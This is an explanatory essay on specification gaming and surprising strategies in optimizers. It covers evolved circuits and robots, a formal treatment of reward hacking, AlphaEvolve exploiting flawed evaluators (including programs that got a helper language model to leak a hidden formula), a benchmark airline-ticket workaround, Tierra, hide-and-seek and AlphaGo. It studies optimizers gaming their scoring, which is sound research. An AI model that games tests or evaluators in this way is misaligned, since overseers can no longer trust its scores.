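William Punch's work on carbon shows that fixing one fault in a simulator can leave others for an optimizer to exploit. Punch and a group of physicists used an evolutionary algorithm to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, hoping to find a new structure similar to the football-shaped buckyball. The physicists supplied a well-tested model of the forces between atoms, and the algorithm used the energy it calculated as the fitness function. The search put all the atoms at the same point in space, where the model gave a very low energy. The physicists changed the model to rule this out, but the next results also had low energies and broke a different law of physics. The physicists then ended the collaboration.

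The physicists in this case really did want low energy, but their model was wrong about the energy of certain arrangements. That makes the case closer to Feldt's aircraft than to Sims's towers, although Lehman and colleagues list it among badly specified fitness functions. A longer objective would not have helped unless it happened to exclude every region where the model was wrong.

Adding a constraint can also open a loophole. One GenProg project limited how much processor time a program could use, to stop runaway computations. GenProg then produced programs that slept forever, which used no processor time. Sleeping would have had no advantage without the limit.

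Yet one patch is sometimes enough. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved neural networks that were supposed to learn, within a lifetime, which objects were food and which were poison. The best networks ignored most of what they sensed. The experiment always alternated food and poison, so a network could score perfectly by eating whatever came after poison and refusing whatever came after food. The team fixed the problem by putting the objects in random order.

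The successful repairs mostly removed whatever the exploit depended on. When the sequence is random, no network can use the last object to predict the next. Letting creatures collapse before the trial prevents tall ones from using the energy of a fall. Ofria's last fix measured copying speed in the environment where it mattered, so there was no separate test to pass. The failed repairs blocked one exploit but left its cause in place. Krcah's second measure still rewarded height unrelated to jumping, and the carbon model still contained errors. With so few cases, though, it is easy to find a pattern after the fact.

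Krcah's problem also had a short solution. Sims had scored jumping by the height of the creature's lowest part. If "lowest" means whichever part is lowest at each moment, a tower scores nothing because its base is on the ground, and a somersaulting pole scores nothing while its head is on the ground. This measure is about as long as the ones Krcah used, but it fits the meaning of "jump" better because a creature has jumped only when all of it is off the ground.

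Objectives are harder to word well for everyday tasks. Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, considers a robot that must cross a room without breaking a vase, and argues that nobody can realistically write down every such contingency in advance. In simulation, researchers can correct a fitness function after each strange result and lose only time and computing power. Lehman notes that this trial and error becomes dangerous if the robot is evolving in an office full of people.

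### When a proxy can be hacked

When the objective is a reward, specification gaming usually goes by the name of reward hacking. Skalse and colleagues gave it a formal treatment by asking when an improvement on a proxy could make things worse on the true reward, the one that captures what the designer wants. Let J(π) be the total reward that a policy π can expect. A proxy and a true reward are hackable, relative to some set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

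J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

Switching from π to π′ raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. If the set contains no such pair, the two rewards are unhackable, and raising the proxy never lowers the true reward.

Their main example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. If the proxy gives 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms, cleaning only the attic scores 1 and cleaning the bedroom and kitchen scores 0. The owner values these at 1 and 2, so the proxy reverses the owner's ranking and is hackable. If the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and omits only the kitchen, it is incomplete but unhackable, because it never reverses the owner's ranking of any two sets of rooms.

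This safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Compare two policies under the proxy that omits the kitchen:

| Policy | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the attic with probability 0.6 and nothing else | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Clean the attic with probability 0.5 and always clean the kitchen | 0.5 | 1.5 |

A proxy reward is hackable if it scores one policy above another that the owner prefers. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives all policies the same value.

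The proof uses the fact that expected reward is a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each situation. If a policy can change all those frequencies slightly in any direction, then for any two sums that rank policies differently, some small change is an improvement under one sum but not the other. Considering only policies close to the best proxy score, or only those that are nearly free of randomness, therefore doesn't help, because both sets still allow small changes in every direction. In a finite set where at least two policies behave differently, however, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently from the true reward but doesn't rank them all equally.

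The theorem assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current situation and action. It applies to proxies with any number of terms. A reward with a thousand terms is hackable if it ranks a single pair of policies in the wrong order, so adding terms doesn't guarantee that hacking is impossible until the ranking is exactly right.

The theorem also reveals very little about what a search will do. It shows that a harmful switch exists, but a search may never make it. In the table above, a robot that already cleans the kitchen could raise its proxy reward by cleaning the attic more often, and it would have no reason to stop cleaning the kitchen. The definition also counts cases where the true reward is high and the proxy reward is low. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a dishwashing reward that undervalues solving climate change, which hardly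 matters because a robot is unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. They call their definition arguably too strict and say that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking.

A later definition is closer to what people usually mean by the term. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) starts from a base policy, such as one the designers already have, and requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward in the situations that policy encounters. Hacking occurs if the policy that maximizes the proxy does worse on the true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition and describes it as less strict than Skalse and colleagues'. The circling boat counts as hacking under this definition if the base policy usually finished the race and circling is the best way to score. It is not enough for a proxy to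 rank two mediocre policies in the wrong order.

### Could a careful designer have foreseen them?

One objection to all these stories is that they describe ordinary mistakes in carelessly set up experiments, so they are weak evidence about optimizers. Most programmers would agree that a test for sorting should check that no numbers are missing. Numerical analysts have long known that Euler's method can add energy, and overflow is a familiar bug. Tall things obviously cover ground when they topple.

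Lehman and colleagues' warning about hindsight bias is a fair reply, but it can't settle the matter because it would apply equally to loopholes that really were obvious. None of these experimenters seems to have recorded beforehand which exploits they expected.

The failed repairs are better evidence because the researchers were already looking for problems and still missed the next exploit. Krcah designed his second measure just after watching towers exploit the first. The physicists had already seen their model put every atom in one place, and Ofria knew that his organisms were exploiting a test.

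Lehman and colleagues report that the original developers of Q\*bert did not know about the blinking-cubes bug after decades of play, but those developers had made the arcade game, not the Atari version. In the BBC's *AI finds novel way to beat classic Q\*bert Atari video game*, Warren Davis, who worked on the arcade game, said that he wasn't familiar with the later version's code and doubted that the arcade game would behave the same way. Although the bug was apparently unknown to both players and the original developers, this doesn't show that it would have surprised whoever wrote the Atari code.

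Closing every loophole would also take more care than the objection implies. Suppose a simulator has 50 loopholes that a search could reach, and a very good designer has a 95% chance of spotting each one. If the chances are independent, the designer will spot all 50 only about 8% of the time, and the search needs only one that the designer missed. Lehman and colleagues say that experienced researchers develop better intuitions, but still get comical results from new simulations.

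Experienced people can foresee that something of this kind will happen. Sims already believed in 1994 that evolving creatures would inevitably find any bug that leaked energy, even a rounding error. In Ronald and Sipper's terms, the next such exploit would be an unsurprising surprise. Feldt went on to make practical use of this, reasoning that if evolved controllers could expose a fault that the simulator's builders had missed, evolution could be used to test software. Feldt's papers on the idea were early contributions to what is now called search-based software engineering.

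## Valid solutions nobody expected

Feldt's aircraft controllers scored well only because the simulator miscalculated the forces. Other unexpected strategies achieve what the designer wanted in ways the designer had not considered. Some arise from competition between learners, as did move 37, which the program AlphaGo played in its Go match against Lee Sedol. A search without an opponent can also produce them by improving on its own last score.

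### A circuit with no clock

Adrian Thompson wanted an electronic circuit that could tell two tones apart. The input was a square wave (a voltage that flips between high and low) at either 1,000 or 10,000 cycles a second, and the output was supposed to be 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other. This is easy with a clock to time the input, or resistors and capacitors to filter it. The circuit in Thompson's *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (1997) had none of these. It had 100 logic cells in one corner of a reconfigurable chip. Each cell reacted in a few nanoseconds, roughly a hundred thousand times faster than the waves it had to distinguish, and many people thought the task was impossible.

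A string of 1,800 bits set what each cell did and how it connected to its neighbours. The evolutionary algorithm started with 50 random strings and tested every candidate on the physical chip. Each test used five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and fitness was essentially the difference between the average output voltages for the two tones. In earlier experiments, Thompson had checked only whether the output was above or below the threshold for a logical 1. Those experiments failed, Thompson argues, because evolution needs a path of very small improvements.

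The best circuit in the first generation put out a constant 5 volts regardless of its input. By generation 220, the best circuit mostly copied its input to its output. By generation 3,500, the best circuit's output looked right on the oscilloscope apart from rare spikes, which disappeared about 600 generations later. The run took two to three weeks and about 250,000 tests.

Halfway through, the output had waveforms that Thompson says would look absurd to a digital designer. Designers use logic gates as switches that are fully on or fully off. But a gate is physically a small group of transistors that amplifies a signal, and gates wired in loops can produce many voltages in between. The fitness function did not rule out these voltages.

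To find out which cells mattered, Thompson fixed their outputs at constant values one after another and kept each change that did no harm. Only 32 cells were necessary. Several of those had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well without them. Thompson suspected that they influenced their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling, but did not establish which.

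The circuit did what Thompson had hoped, and only the way it worked was surprising. In that respect it resembles Ronald and Sipper's imagined office robot, which picks up rubbish although its engineer can't explain why.

Retellings tend to exaggerate how fragile the circuit was. Lehman and colleagues write that it worked only in the specific temperature conditions of the lab. Thompson reports that it worked perfectly over the whole 10°C range to which the population had been exposed, and produced stray pulses outside it. On a different part of the same chip, the best circuit lost about 7% of its fitness. Another member of the final population came within 0.1% of perfect there, and 100 more generations made up the difference. A manufacturer would still want a circuit that works on any chip in any weather, and by that standard the evolved one exploited a gap in the objective. Thompson proposed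 scoring each candidate on about ten chips held at different temperatures to fix this.

### A step counter and a compact program

Laura Grabowski and colleagues evolved digital organisms to follow a trail of nutrients. An organism could sense whether there was food underneath it and whether the trail turned left or right, but not where the trail ended. It gained fitness for covering more of the trail and lost some for stepping off, so the researchers expected even the best possible organism to take one step too many and incur a small penalty. In one run, however, an organism got a perfect score. According to Lehman and colleagues, it had evolved a step counter and stopped after a fixed number of steps, exactly at the end of the trail.

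A fixed count presumably works only on trails of one length. If the researchers wanted organisms that could follow any trail, the counter is more like the networks that relied on food and poison alternating than like a general solution.

Babak Hodjat's system evolved rules for a multiplexer, a device that passes on one of several input signals. The winning program had fewer rules than the job seemed to need. The team suspected a bug in the fitness calculation, so they tested the program on every possible input, and it was right every time. The program relied partly on the order in which the computer applied the rules, which let it leave some conditions out.

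### Disabled robots that moved anyway

Moriarty and Miikkulainen (1996) evolved neural networks that moved a simulated robot arm to a target in mid-air. A change to the simulator accidentally disabled the arm's main motor, so the arm could not turn towards distant targets, and evolution took five times as long. The evolved controllers drew the elbow slowly away from the target and whipped it back, and the inertia turned the whole robot. They repeated this until the arm reached the target.

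In a later experiment, Ecarlat and colleagues evolved a collection of controllers for a robot arm, aiming to move a small box to as many places on a table as possible. They disabled the gripper on purpose so that it could not open or close, and expected the arm to do little more than push the box about clumsily. Some of the controllers pushed the box towards the base of the arm, then swept the closed gripper across the table so fast that the box forced its fingers apart and stuck between them. The arm could then carry the box almost anywhere. Lehman and colleagues list this case alongside software bugs, presumably because it undid the handicap the experimenters had imposed, but it did achieve the stated goal of moving the box.

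The third robot had six legs, and Cully and colleagues wanted it to recover quickly from damage, so they used a simulator to build a large stock of gaits in advance. They sorted gaits by the fraction of time that each foot touched the ground, and looked for the fastest gait for every combination. One combination required all six feet to stay off the ground the whole time. The team thought this was impossible, but the search found a gait in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

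The gripper and the elbow walk, in which the robot moves without using its feet, both came from the MAP-Elites algorithm. An ordinary evolutionary algorithm favours the candidates that score highest overall. MAP-Elites divides candidates into cells according to what they do and keeps the best one in each cell, so a slow gait survives as long as nothing faster shares its cell. Rounding each foot's share of ground contact to one of five values gives 5^6, or 15,625, cells for six feet. MAP-Elites therefore runs thousands of linked searches, and the elbow walk was the best result in only one of them. A search for speed alone would have kept the elbow walk only if it had been among the fastest gaits, and Lehman and colleagues don't suggest it was.

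These two stories are therefore weak evidence about what a single simple objective leads to. The arm that whipped its elbow is better evidence, because the researchers wanted only for it to reach its target. However, that surprise depended on a broken motor that nobody knew about.

### How AlphaEvolve searches

None of these stories comes with a count of the runs in which nothing odd happened. Researchers have since applied one kind of search to whole lists of mathematical problems and reported the failures as well. The system is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025. It is an evolutionary algorithm whose candidates are computer programs and whose mutations come from a language model. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, describe the loop, which goes roughly like this:

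1. The user supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program, and an evaluator, which is code that runs any candidate and gives it a score.
2. The system picks some of the better programs found so far and puts them into a prompt.
3. A language model writes altered versions of them.
4. The evaluator runs and scores each new program.
5. The better ones join the database, and the loop returns to step 2.

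For most of the mathematics, the evolved programs searched for an answer rather than writing one down directly. Each had a fixed time limit, say 100 seconds, to improve on the best answer so far. One slow call to the language model could then lead to millions of quick trials.

AlphaEvolve also keeps some variety, using methods such as MAP-Elites to balance diverse programs against high-scoring ones in its database (*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, 2026). Unlike Cully's team, its users usually want only the top score, and the variety is meant to help the search reach it.

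AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. The schoolbook method takes 64 multiplications for two 4×4 matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. Treating a 4×4 matrix as a 2×2 grid of 2×2 blocks allows his method to be applied twice, for a total of 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found a method that needs 48 when the entries are complex numbers. The reduction is greater for larger matrices, because they can be treated as 4×4 grids of smaller matrices. For matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, the new method takes 48^5 multiplications instead of 49^5, or about 10% fewer. Anyone can check the method by multiplying out its formulas, so its high score is unlikely to depend on a loophole.

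### How many problems gave something new

*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) summarizes the results that Google DeepMind published with the system, which cover 54 sizes of matrix multiplication and more than 50 open problems elsewhere in mathematics. Georgiev and colleagues then reported on 67 problems in full but gave no overall tally, so the table's figures for their set are a rough count of their individual results. A problem counts as improved if AlphaEvolve beat the previous best in at least one version of it.

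| Problem set | Improved | Matched | Fell short |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 matrix sizes | 14 (26%) | 38 (70%) | 2 (4%) |
| More than 50 open problems | about 20% | about 75% | about 5% |
| Georgiev and colleagues' 67 problems | about 24 (36%) | about 35 (52%) | about 8 (12%) |

The middle column for the 67 problems includes textbook inequalities whose best answer was already proven, conjectures for which the search found no counterexample, and a few preliminary experiments. Many of the open problems appear in both of the last two rows, so adding those rows would count them twice.

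In all three sets, then, the search usually arrived at the answer people already had. Even the higher figure of 36% can't serve as a general rate, because the researchers mostly picked problems that suit this kind of search, in which a candidate's score can improve gradually.

These figures also don't measure how often a run produces something unexpected. Georgiev and colleagues ran one problem 170 times to compare computing budgets, but they reported average progress, not how often a run produced something different. The successes are also partly the work of the people who guided the searches. On other problems, Georgiev and colleagues ran the search, looked at the result, and tried again with better advice. For example, AlphaEvolve could not improve a bound on difference bases (small sets of whole numbers whose differences cover every number up to some limit) until the researchers gave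 it code for a classical construction. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) likewise describes experts spending months discovering the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

### Scores that were too good

An automatic evaluator is only as exact as its code. Georgiev and colleagues describe three cases of a "cheating phenomenon" in which the search exploited flaws in the set-up.

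On the first problem the researchers tried, AlphaEvolve could propose any mathematical function, and the evaluator numerically estimated certain areas under the function's curve. AlphaEvolve always ended up with wildly irregular functions that made the estimates wrong and the scores impossibly high. The researchers say that if they tried again, they would allow only bounded functions made of flat steps of fixed width, which had worked well on similar problems.

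The second case involved networks of points joined by lines. A network with many lines must contain at least a certain number of triangles, and the task was to trace that minimum for every density of lines. AlphaEvolve returned 100 networks, each of which gave one point on a graph of triangles against lines. The evaluator joined these points with straight segments and gave higher scores for a smaller area underneath. But the curve of true minimums bulges upwards in places, so a segment between two valid points can pass below it, through combinations of lines and triangles that no network can have. The search placed its points where the segments cut off as much of the bulges as possible. The researchers noticed because the area was smaller than the proven minimum. They replaced the segments with lines that never dip below the true curve, and the search converged on the correct answer.

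The error was easy to catch because the right answer was known. On an open problem, an impossible score can look just like a discovery until somebody checks the object another way.

In the last case, AlphaEvolve evolved programs to play a guessing game. The programs had to identify a hidden function and could pay to ask simple questions of a cheap language model that had access to the function. Some wordings led this model to repeat the formula in its answer, for instance while explaining whether the function was periodic. The best programs got the model to reveal the formula as quickly as possible. Restricting the answers to yes or no prevented this, although the model's answers were often wrong.

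### Did a better score mean a new idea?

AlphaEvolve set one of the clearest new records, but people had predicted the number. The problem is to choose as many points as possible on a 64×64 grid so that no three of them form an isosceles triangle. The best known answer was 110. Earlier researchers had guessed that 112 was possible because the best counts for grids of side 16 and 32 were 28 and 56, but they failed to find such a set in many months of trying. Georgiev and colleagues told AlphaEvolve that good sets are probably nearly symmetrical in four ways, with most of their points near the edge. After a few days it found a set of 112 points. The arrangement was new, but much of its shape came from the advice.

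On another problem, the search did overturn a belief the researchers held beforehand. The problem concerns polynomials whose roots, the values at which they equal zero, add up to zero. A critical point is a value at which the polynomial's slope is zero. The goal is to find how large the sum of the fourth powers of the critical points' sizes can be, as a fraction of the same sum for the roots. For polynomials with five roots, the researchers' analysis implied a maximum of 3/5, and they set AlphaEvolve to find extreme polynomials that would confirm their analysis.

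The search stopped short, at about 0.543. The kind of polynomial it found has, for example, the roots 2, 2, 2, −3 and −3, with critical points at 2, 2, −3 and −1:

(2⁴ + 2⁴ + 3⁴ + 1⁴) / (3 × 2⁴ + 2 × 3⁴) = 114/210 ≈ 0.543

Reaching 3/5 would take five real roots of equal size, and an odd number of those can't add up to zero unless they are all zero. The authors had overlooked this. They proposed corrected inequalities, which a mathematician named Tang later proved. This is better evidence of surprise than most of the older anecdotes, because the expectation was built into the task. Unusually, though, the surprise came from a score lower than they expected.

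Sometimes people improved on what the search found. On a problem about sets of points in finite geometries, AlphaEvolve built a promising construction from complicated surfaces. The researchers simplified it by hand, added a probabilistic argument, and got a construction that beat both AlphaEvolve's and the previous record. On a problem about sums and differences of whole numbers, mathematicians soon beat AlphaEvolve's record using methods closer to the original ones.

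Georgiev and colleagues judged AlphaEvolve best at finding results already within reach of current mathematics, where nobody had spent the time to find the right combination of standard ideas. They thought it was probably the wrong tool for problems that need deep new insight. This fits the numbers above, since a better score usually involved an unfamiliar object but much less often an unfamiliar idea.

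Their verdict applies to one system in 2025. An open-source successor, *CodeEvolve* (2025), matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 benchmarks, but that comparison doesn't show how many of the solutions were new. Other AI systems have since gone much further in mathematics. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) lists ten results from an internal OpenAI model called Astra that resolve or advance longstanding problems, including the existence of non-sofic groups, a well-known question in algebra. These results are hard to explain as patient recombination alone. But the list doesn't include how many problems the model attempted, so it can't be compared with the shares in the table.

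### The airline ticket

Mathematicians broadly agree on what counts as a better bound, but the right result is much less clear for an airline booking in a test called τ²-bench. In the test, described in OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench*, a language model plays an airline support agent who must follow a policy manual, talk to a simulated customer, and use software tools to change bookings or issue refunds. In the disputed case, a customer with a basic economy ticket wanted different flights. The manual forbade changing flights on such tickets, so the expected response in the test was to refuse.

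When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it described how the model had handled this. The manual allowed customers to upgrade to a higher cabin and allowed flight changes on the higher class of ticket, so the model upgraded the ticket and then changed the flights. The customer could even move back down afterwards. The model had noted in its reasoning that all this was within the policy. The test recorded a failure even though the customer got help.

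The strategy scored badly on the test, so by that measure it is neither specification gaming nor a novel strategy in the sense used here, since both require a high score. It could be either only if we take the objective to be "help the customer within the written rules". It then scores very well, and the argument is about whether the airline would have wanted it.

That depends on why the airline forbids the change. If the point is to make people pay for flexibility, a customer who buys the upgrade has done what the airline wanted. Returning to basic economy afterward is harder to defend, because if the airline refunds the fare difference, the customer has had the flexibility for free and the rule no longer serves its purpose. A human agent who knew the trick might use it for a customer in distress and still expect a manager to close the loophole soon afterward.

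The agent's solution may have been valid despite the failing grade, since answer keys for this kind of test are often wrong. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)* warns that 24 of the 50 airline tasks in the test's predecessor have known problems, and Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* mentions keys that contradict the airline's own policy. Those faults are in an older version, so they don't show that this key was mistaken. But a key that accepts only a refusal fails both an agent that breaks the rules and one that finds a permitted route the key's author never thought of. Anyone who looks for unexpected strategies only among the high scores will miss those permitted routes.

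## Competition between learners as a source of new strategies

In a contest, a strategy's score depends on its opponents. By contrast, AlphaEvolve's evaluator gives a program the same score whatever else the search has found, and a robot scored on distance gets 12 for covering 12 metres however far its rivals go. If the opponents in a contest are also learning, a fixed strategy can score well one week and badly the next, so the problem keeps changing even if the objective is always just to win.

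Suppose a hider in a game of hide-and-seek scores 1 for staying out of sight and −1 otherwise. A fort always defeats seekers on foot and never defeats seekers who bring a ramp. Seekers have no use for ramps until hiders build forts. If a share r of seekers use ramps, building a fort scores (1 − r) − r = 1 − 2r on average. If running away averages −0.4 against both kinds of seeker, forts are the better choice until 70% of seekers use ramps. After that, hiders do better to run, unless they find a new strategy, such as locking the ramps away.

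Biologists call such a series of measures and countermeasures an arms race. Machine-learning researchers often start one through self-play, in which a learner trains against copies of itself, so its opponents are always about as skilled as it is. But an arms race may stop producing new strategies. For example, two learners playing rock-paper-scissors can cycle through the same three moves forever.

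### Parasites in Tierra

In 1990 the biologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a software world described in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991). It was a block of memory with room for 60,000 instructions. Ray put in one hand-written program of 80 instructions that could only copy itself. The copies took turns on the processor, and random errors altered them. Once the memory was about 80% full, a routine called the reaper began deleting programs, mostly the oldest and the most error-prone.

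Ray wrote no fitness function for Tierra. Programs became more common only by leaving more copies. Strictly speaking, Tierra had no objective, although its rules could partly serve as one. One setting determined how much processor time a program got for its length, and so whether selection favoured short programs, long ones or neither.

Parasites were possible because of how Tierra's programs found their own parts. In most machine code, a jump instruction gives the numerical address of its target. In Tierra, it gives a short pattern of 0s and 1s, and the system searches in both directions for the nearest complementary pattern, with a 1 for every 0 and a 0 for every 1. Ray took the idea from molecules, which find each other by matching shapes. The first program marked its end with 1110 and its copying routine with 1100, so it called the routine by searching for the complement of 0011. A program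 could write only in its own memory, but it could run any code within range, including a neighbour's.

A single flipped bit turns 1100 into 1110, the marker for the end of the program. A program with this error measures its own length as 45 instructions instead of 80, and its offspring lack the copying routine. Such an offspring is a parasite. It cannot reproduce alone, but if an intact program lies close enough, its search for 1100 leads to the neighbour's copying routine, which copies the parasite. The neighbour is not directly harmed, but it now competes with a smaller and faster program.

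Ray reports that parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions of a run. In hindsight, this is unsurprising given the mutation rates. The first program has 400 bits, and each copy flips an average of 0.03 to 0.08 bits, so the bit that produces a parasite when flipped does so about once in 5,000 to 12,500 copies. At roughly 800 instructions per copy, that is once every 4 to 10 million instructions, and other errors can presumably produce parasites too.

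Some programs of 79 instructions then developed immunity to the 45-instruction parasite, which soon died out among them. A 51-instruction parasite, one step removed from the first, got around this immunity, but 14 other programs of the same length could not.

Hyper-parasites then evolved, with a copying routine that never returned control. When a parasite ran the routine, it replaced the parasite's record of its own location and length with the hyper-parasite's, and the parasite then spent its processor time copying the hyper-parasite. This drove the parasites to extinction. Among the closely related programs that remained, a 61-instruction type evolved that could reproduce only beside a similar neighbour, because each passed control to the next. Cheaters of 27 instructions then evolved that sat between these neighbours and intercepted control as it passed.

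In Messenger's *Digital Darwinism* (1992), a University of Delaware magazine article, Ray said "I had no idea" that all these types would appear. But Ray had set out to produce something nobody had designed, and the types are familiar to ecologists. Lehman and colleagues classify Tierra as an example of convergence with biology. The result is close to what Ronald and Sipper call unsurprising surprise. Ray also doesn't report the share of runs in which each type evolved.

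### Six stages of hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI studied an arms race with a written objective. They trained teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated space with movable boxes, two ramps and randomly placed walls. At each time step, every hider received 1 if all the hiders were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. The only other incentive was a penalty for straying too far. Agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. For the first 40% of each game, the seekers could not move and neither team scored.

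Up to six strategies appeared in turn:

| Stage | New strategy | Games played, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seekers chase and hiders run | From the start |
| 2 | Hiders build forts from boxes and lock them | 25 million |
| 3 | Seekers use ramps to climb in | 100 million |
| 4 | Hiders lock the ramps at the edge of the play area | 110 million |
| 5 | Seekers ride on top of boxes to the fort | 380 million |
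| 6 | Hiders lock every box before building | Later still |

Baker and colleagues had expected stage 4 to be the last, since the hiders seemed to have removed the seekers' only tool. But the seekers could still walk up a locked ramp onto a box and grab the box beneath them. The simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground, so the box moved with the seeker on top. The researchers called this "surfing" and listed it among the small inaccuracies their agents exploited.

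It is hard to say how consistently the stages appear, because Baker and colleagues plot only three runs, each with a different random seed, and mark the stages on the average. Even if all three runs went through all six stages, the true rate could be as low as about 37% at the usual 95% confidence level. The timings are also rough, since the counts above put stage 4 at about 110 million games, while another passage gives 132 million for the standard set-up.

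Weaker training produced fewer strategies, even with the reward unchanged. Each training update normally used a batch of 64,000 short stretches of play. Halving the batch made little difference to the number of games needed, but with 16,000 or 8,000 training never converged. When the network that estimates future reward during training received only what the agents could see, instead of the whole scene, agents with the same computing budget never got beyond strategies involving ramps.

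A variant of the game gives better evidence of surprise, because Baker and colleagues expected the hiders to build a large fort around food that the seekers were trying to collect. Seekers scored by collecting the food, and hiders lost whatever the seekers gained. Instead of building the fort, the hiders pushed the seekers into a corner while the seekers still couldn't move, and boxed them in. The researchers tried several versions of a penalty for hiders who stood near the walls. The hiders learned the same strategy under all of them, though it took up to four times as long under one version as under another.

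### Hide-and-seek with prior knowledge

The 2019 agents started with random networks and had to learn how objects move before they could build anything. *AgentGarten* (Chi, Miao and colleagues, 2026) ran a simpler version with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which already knew much about objects and tools from its training. One hider prepared the scene, then one seeker searched it. Both saw only camera-like images and acted by writing short Python programs. After every round of five games, the hider and seeker each reviewed their attempts and added notes to a "playbook" for the next round.

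The hiders built a shelter by round 4, within 20 games instead of 25 million, and the seekers used a ramp by round 10, within 50 games instead of 100 million. Chi and colleagues warn against reading this as a ratio of learning efficiency, because the two kinds of agent had such different things to learn.

Prior knowledge changes which strategies an agent is likely to try. An agent acting at random will very rarely drag a ramp to a wall, climb it and drop down on the other side, but one that knows what ramps are for may try this early and then only need to practice carrying it out. In one game, a seeker's jump fell short, so it moved the ramp closer and tried again.

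The same knowledge makes the result weaker evidence that the model discovered these strategies itself. Anyone who knew what the model had learned could have predicted shelters and ramps. The 2019 experiment was also well known, so the model's training data probably included descriptions of it. Box surfing would have been stronger evidence, because it depended on a quirk of one simulator that general knowledge of ramps would not suggest. Chi and colleagues report nothing like it, and they describe only one run.

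### Move 37

AlphaGo started from human knowledge as well. According to Silver (2016), one network first learned to predict the moves of expert Go players. Self-play then trained a copy of it to win games instead of imitating experts, and another network learned to estimate who would win from a given position. During a game, AlphaGo combined such networks with a search through possible sequences of moves. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one.

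AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol startled both Lee and the commentators. Google put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. The figure presumably came from the network that predicted human moves, which gives every legal move a probability. This makes it unusually good evidence of surprise, because it is based on a numerical model of how people play rather than on anyone's memory of being surprised.

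The probability of 1 in 10,000 for move 37 measures how unusual the move was, not how good, since a terrible move can be just as improbable. People also singled out move 37 afterwards from the hundreds that AlphaGo played in the match. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* gives the same odds for a human move, Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which helped him win it.

Researchers can use later human games to judge whether such play was worth learning from. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, analysed 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. In each game they found the first move that produced a sequence absent from all earlier games in their data. This move tends to come later as more games are recorded, but it began to come markedly earlier after superhuman programs arrived in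 2016 and 2017.

Novel moves also got better. Shin and colleagues scored each move by comparing its chance of winning with that of the best move found by KataGo, a superhuman Go program. Before such programs existed, novel moves scored 0.61 points lower than familiar ones, allowing for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards the gap was 0.09 points. Memorizing the programs' moves can't explain all of the improvement, because quality and novelty also rose among the moves that differed from KataGo's choice.

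*Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) found that Go players improved little after AlphaGo's debut but clearly improved after open-source programs and analysis tools became available. This timing suggests that players needed to be able to explore positions of their own, not just watch AlphaGo.

Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, found a much smaller effect in 118,348 human games played since 1600. AI disturbed the distribution of opening moves only modestly and briefly, and there had already been an explosion of new openings in the early twentieth century. The two results are compatible because Beheim concentrated on the first two moves, whereas Shin and colleagues followed the first 60. Players may have kept the same first moves but departed from known sequences sooner after that.

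Human players may also have been moving toward some of the programs' strategies already. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* compares 300 years of human games with the choices of an algorithm similar to AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned without human games. Human moves increasingly matched the algorithm's even before anyone could consult it, and agreement rose steeply from 2017.

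### How much comes from the objective

Baker and colleagues varied the hide-and-seek world while keeping the reward the same. With randomly placed walls, all six stages appeared, even with one player on each side. Without walls, teams of up to three reached four stages, and single players reached only two, with hiders running away behind boxes they carried as shields. Walls give hiders something to build against but also make the training games more varied, so this comparison doesn't show which effect mattered.

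Another variant gave hiders extra reward for eating food while out of sight. The food reappeared at random places within a central square, and changing the square's size was enough to change the hiders' strategy. When the square's sides were a fifth as long as the play area's, the hiders built a fort around the whole square, but when the sides were a quarter as long, the hiders ignored the food and built a small fort for themselves.

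The contribution of opponents is harder to isolate. Baker and colleagues also trained agents in a similar world without a contest, rewarding them for reaching unfamiliar situations. The agents moved boxes a lot when novelty was measured only by the boxes' positions, but much less when it was measured by everything they could observe. This suggests that competition directed agents towards useful objects without anyone having to specify them. But the comparison changed the reward as well as removing the opponents, so it can't separate the effects of those two changes.

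The crucial rule in Tierra let programs run a neighbour's code. If Ray had prevented this, as he prevented programs from overwriting each other, the 45-instruction program could not have reproduced, and the hyper-parasites would have had nothing to exploit.

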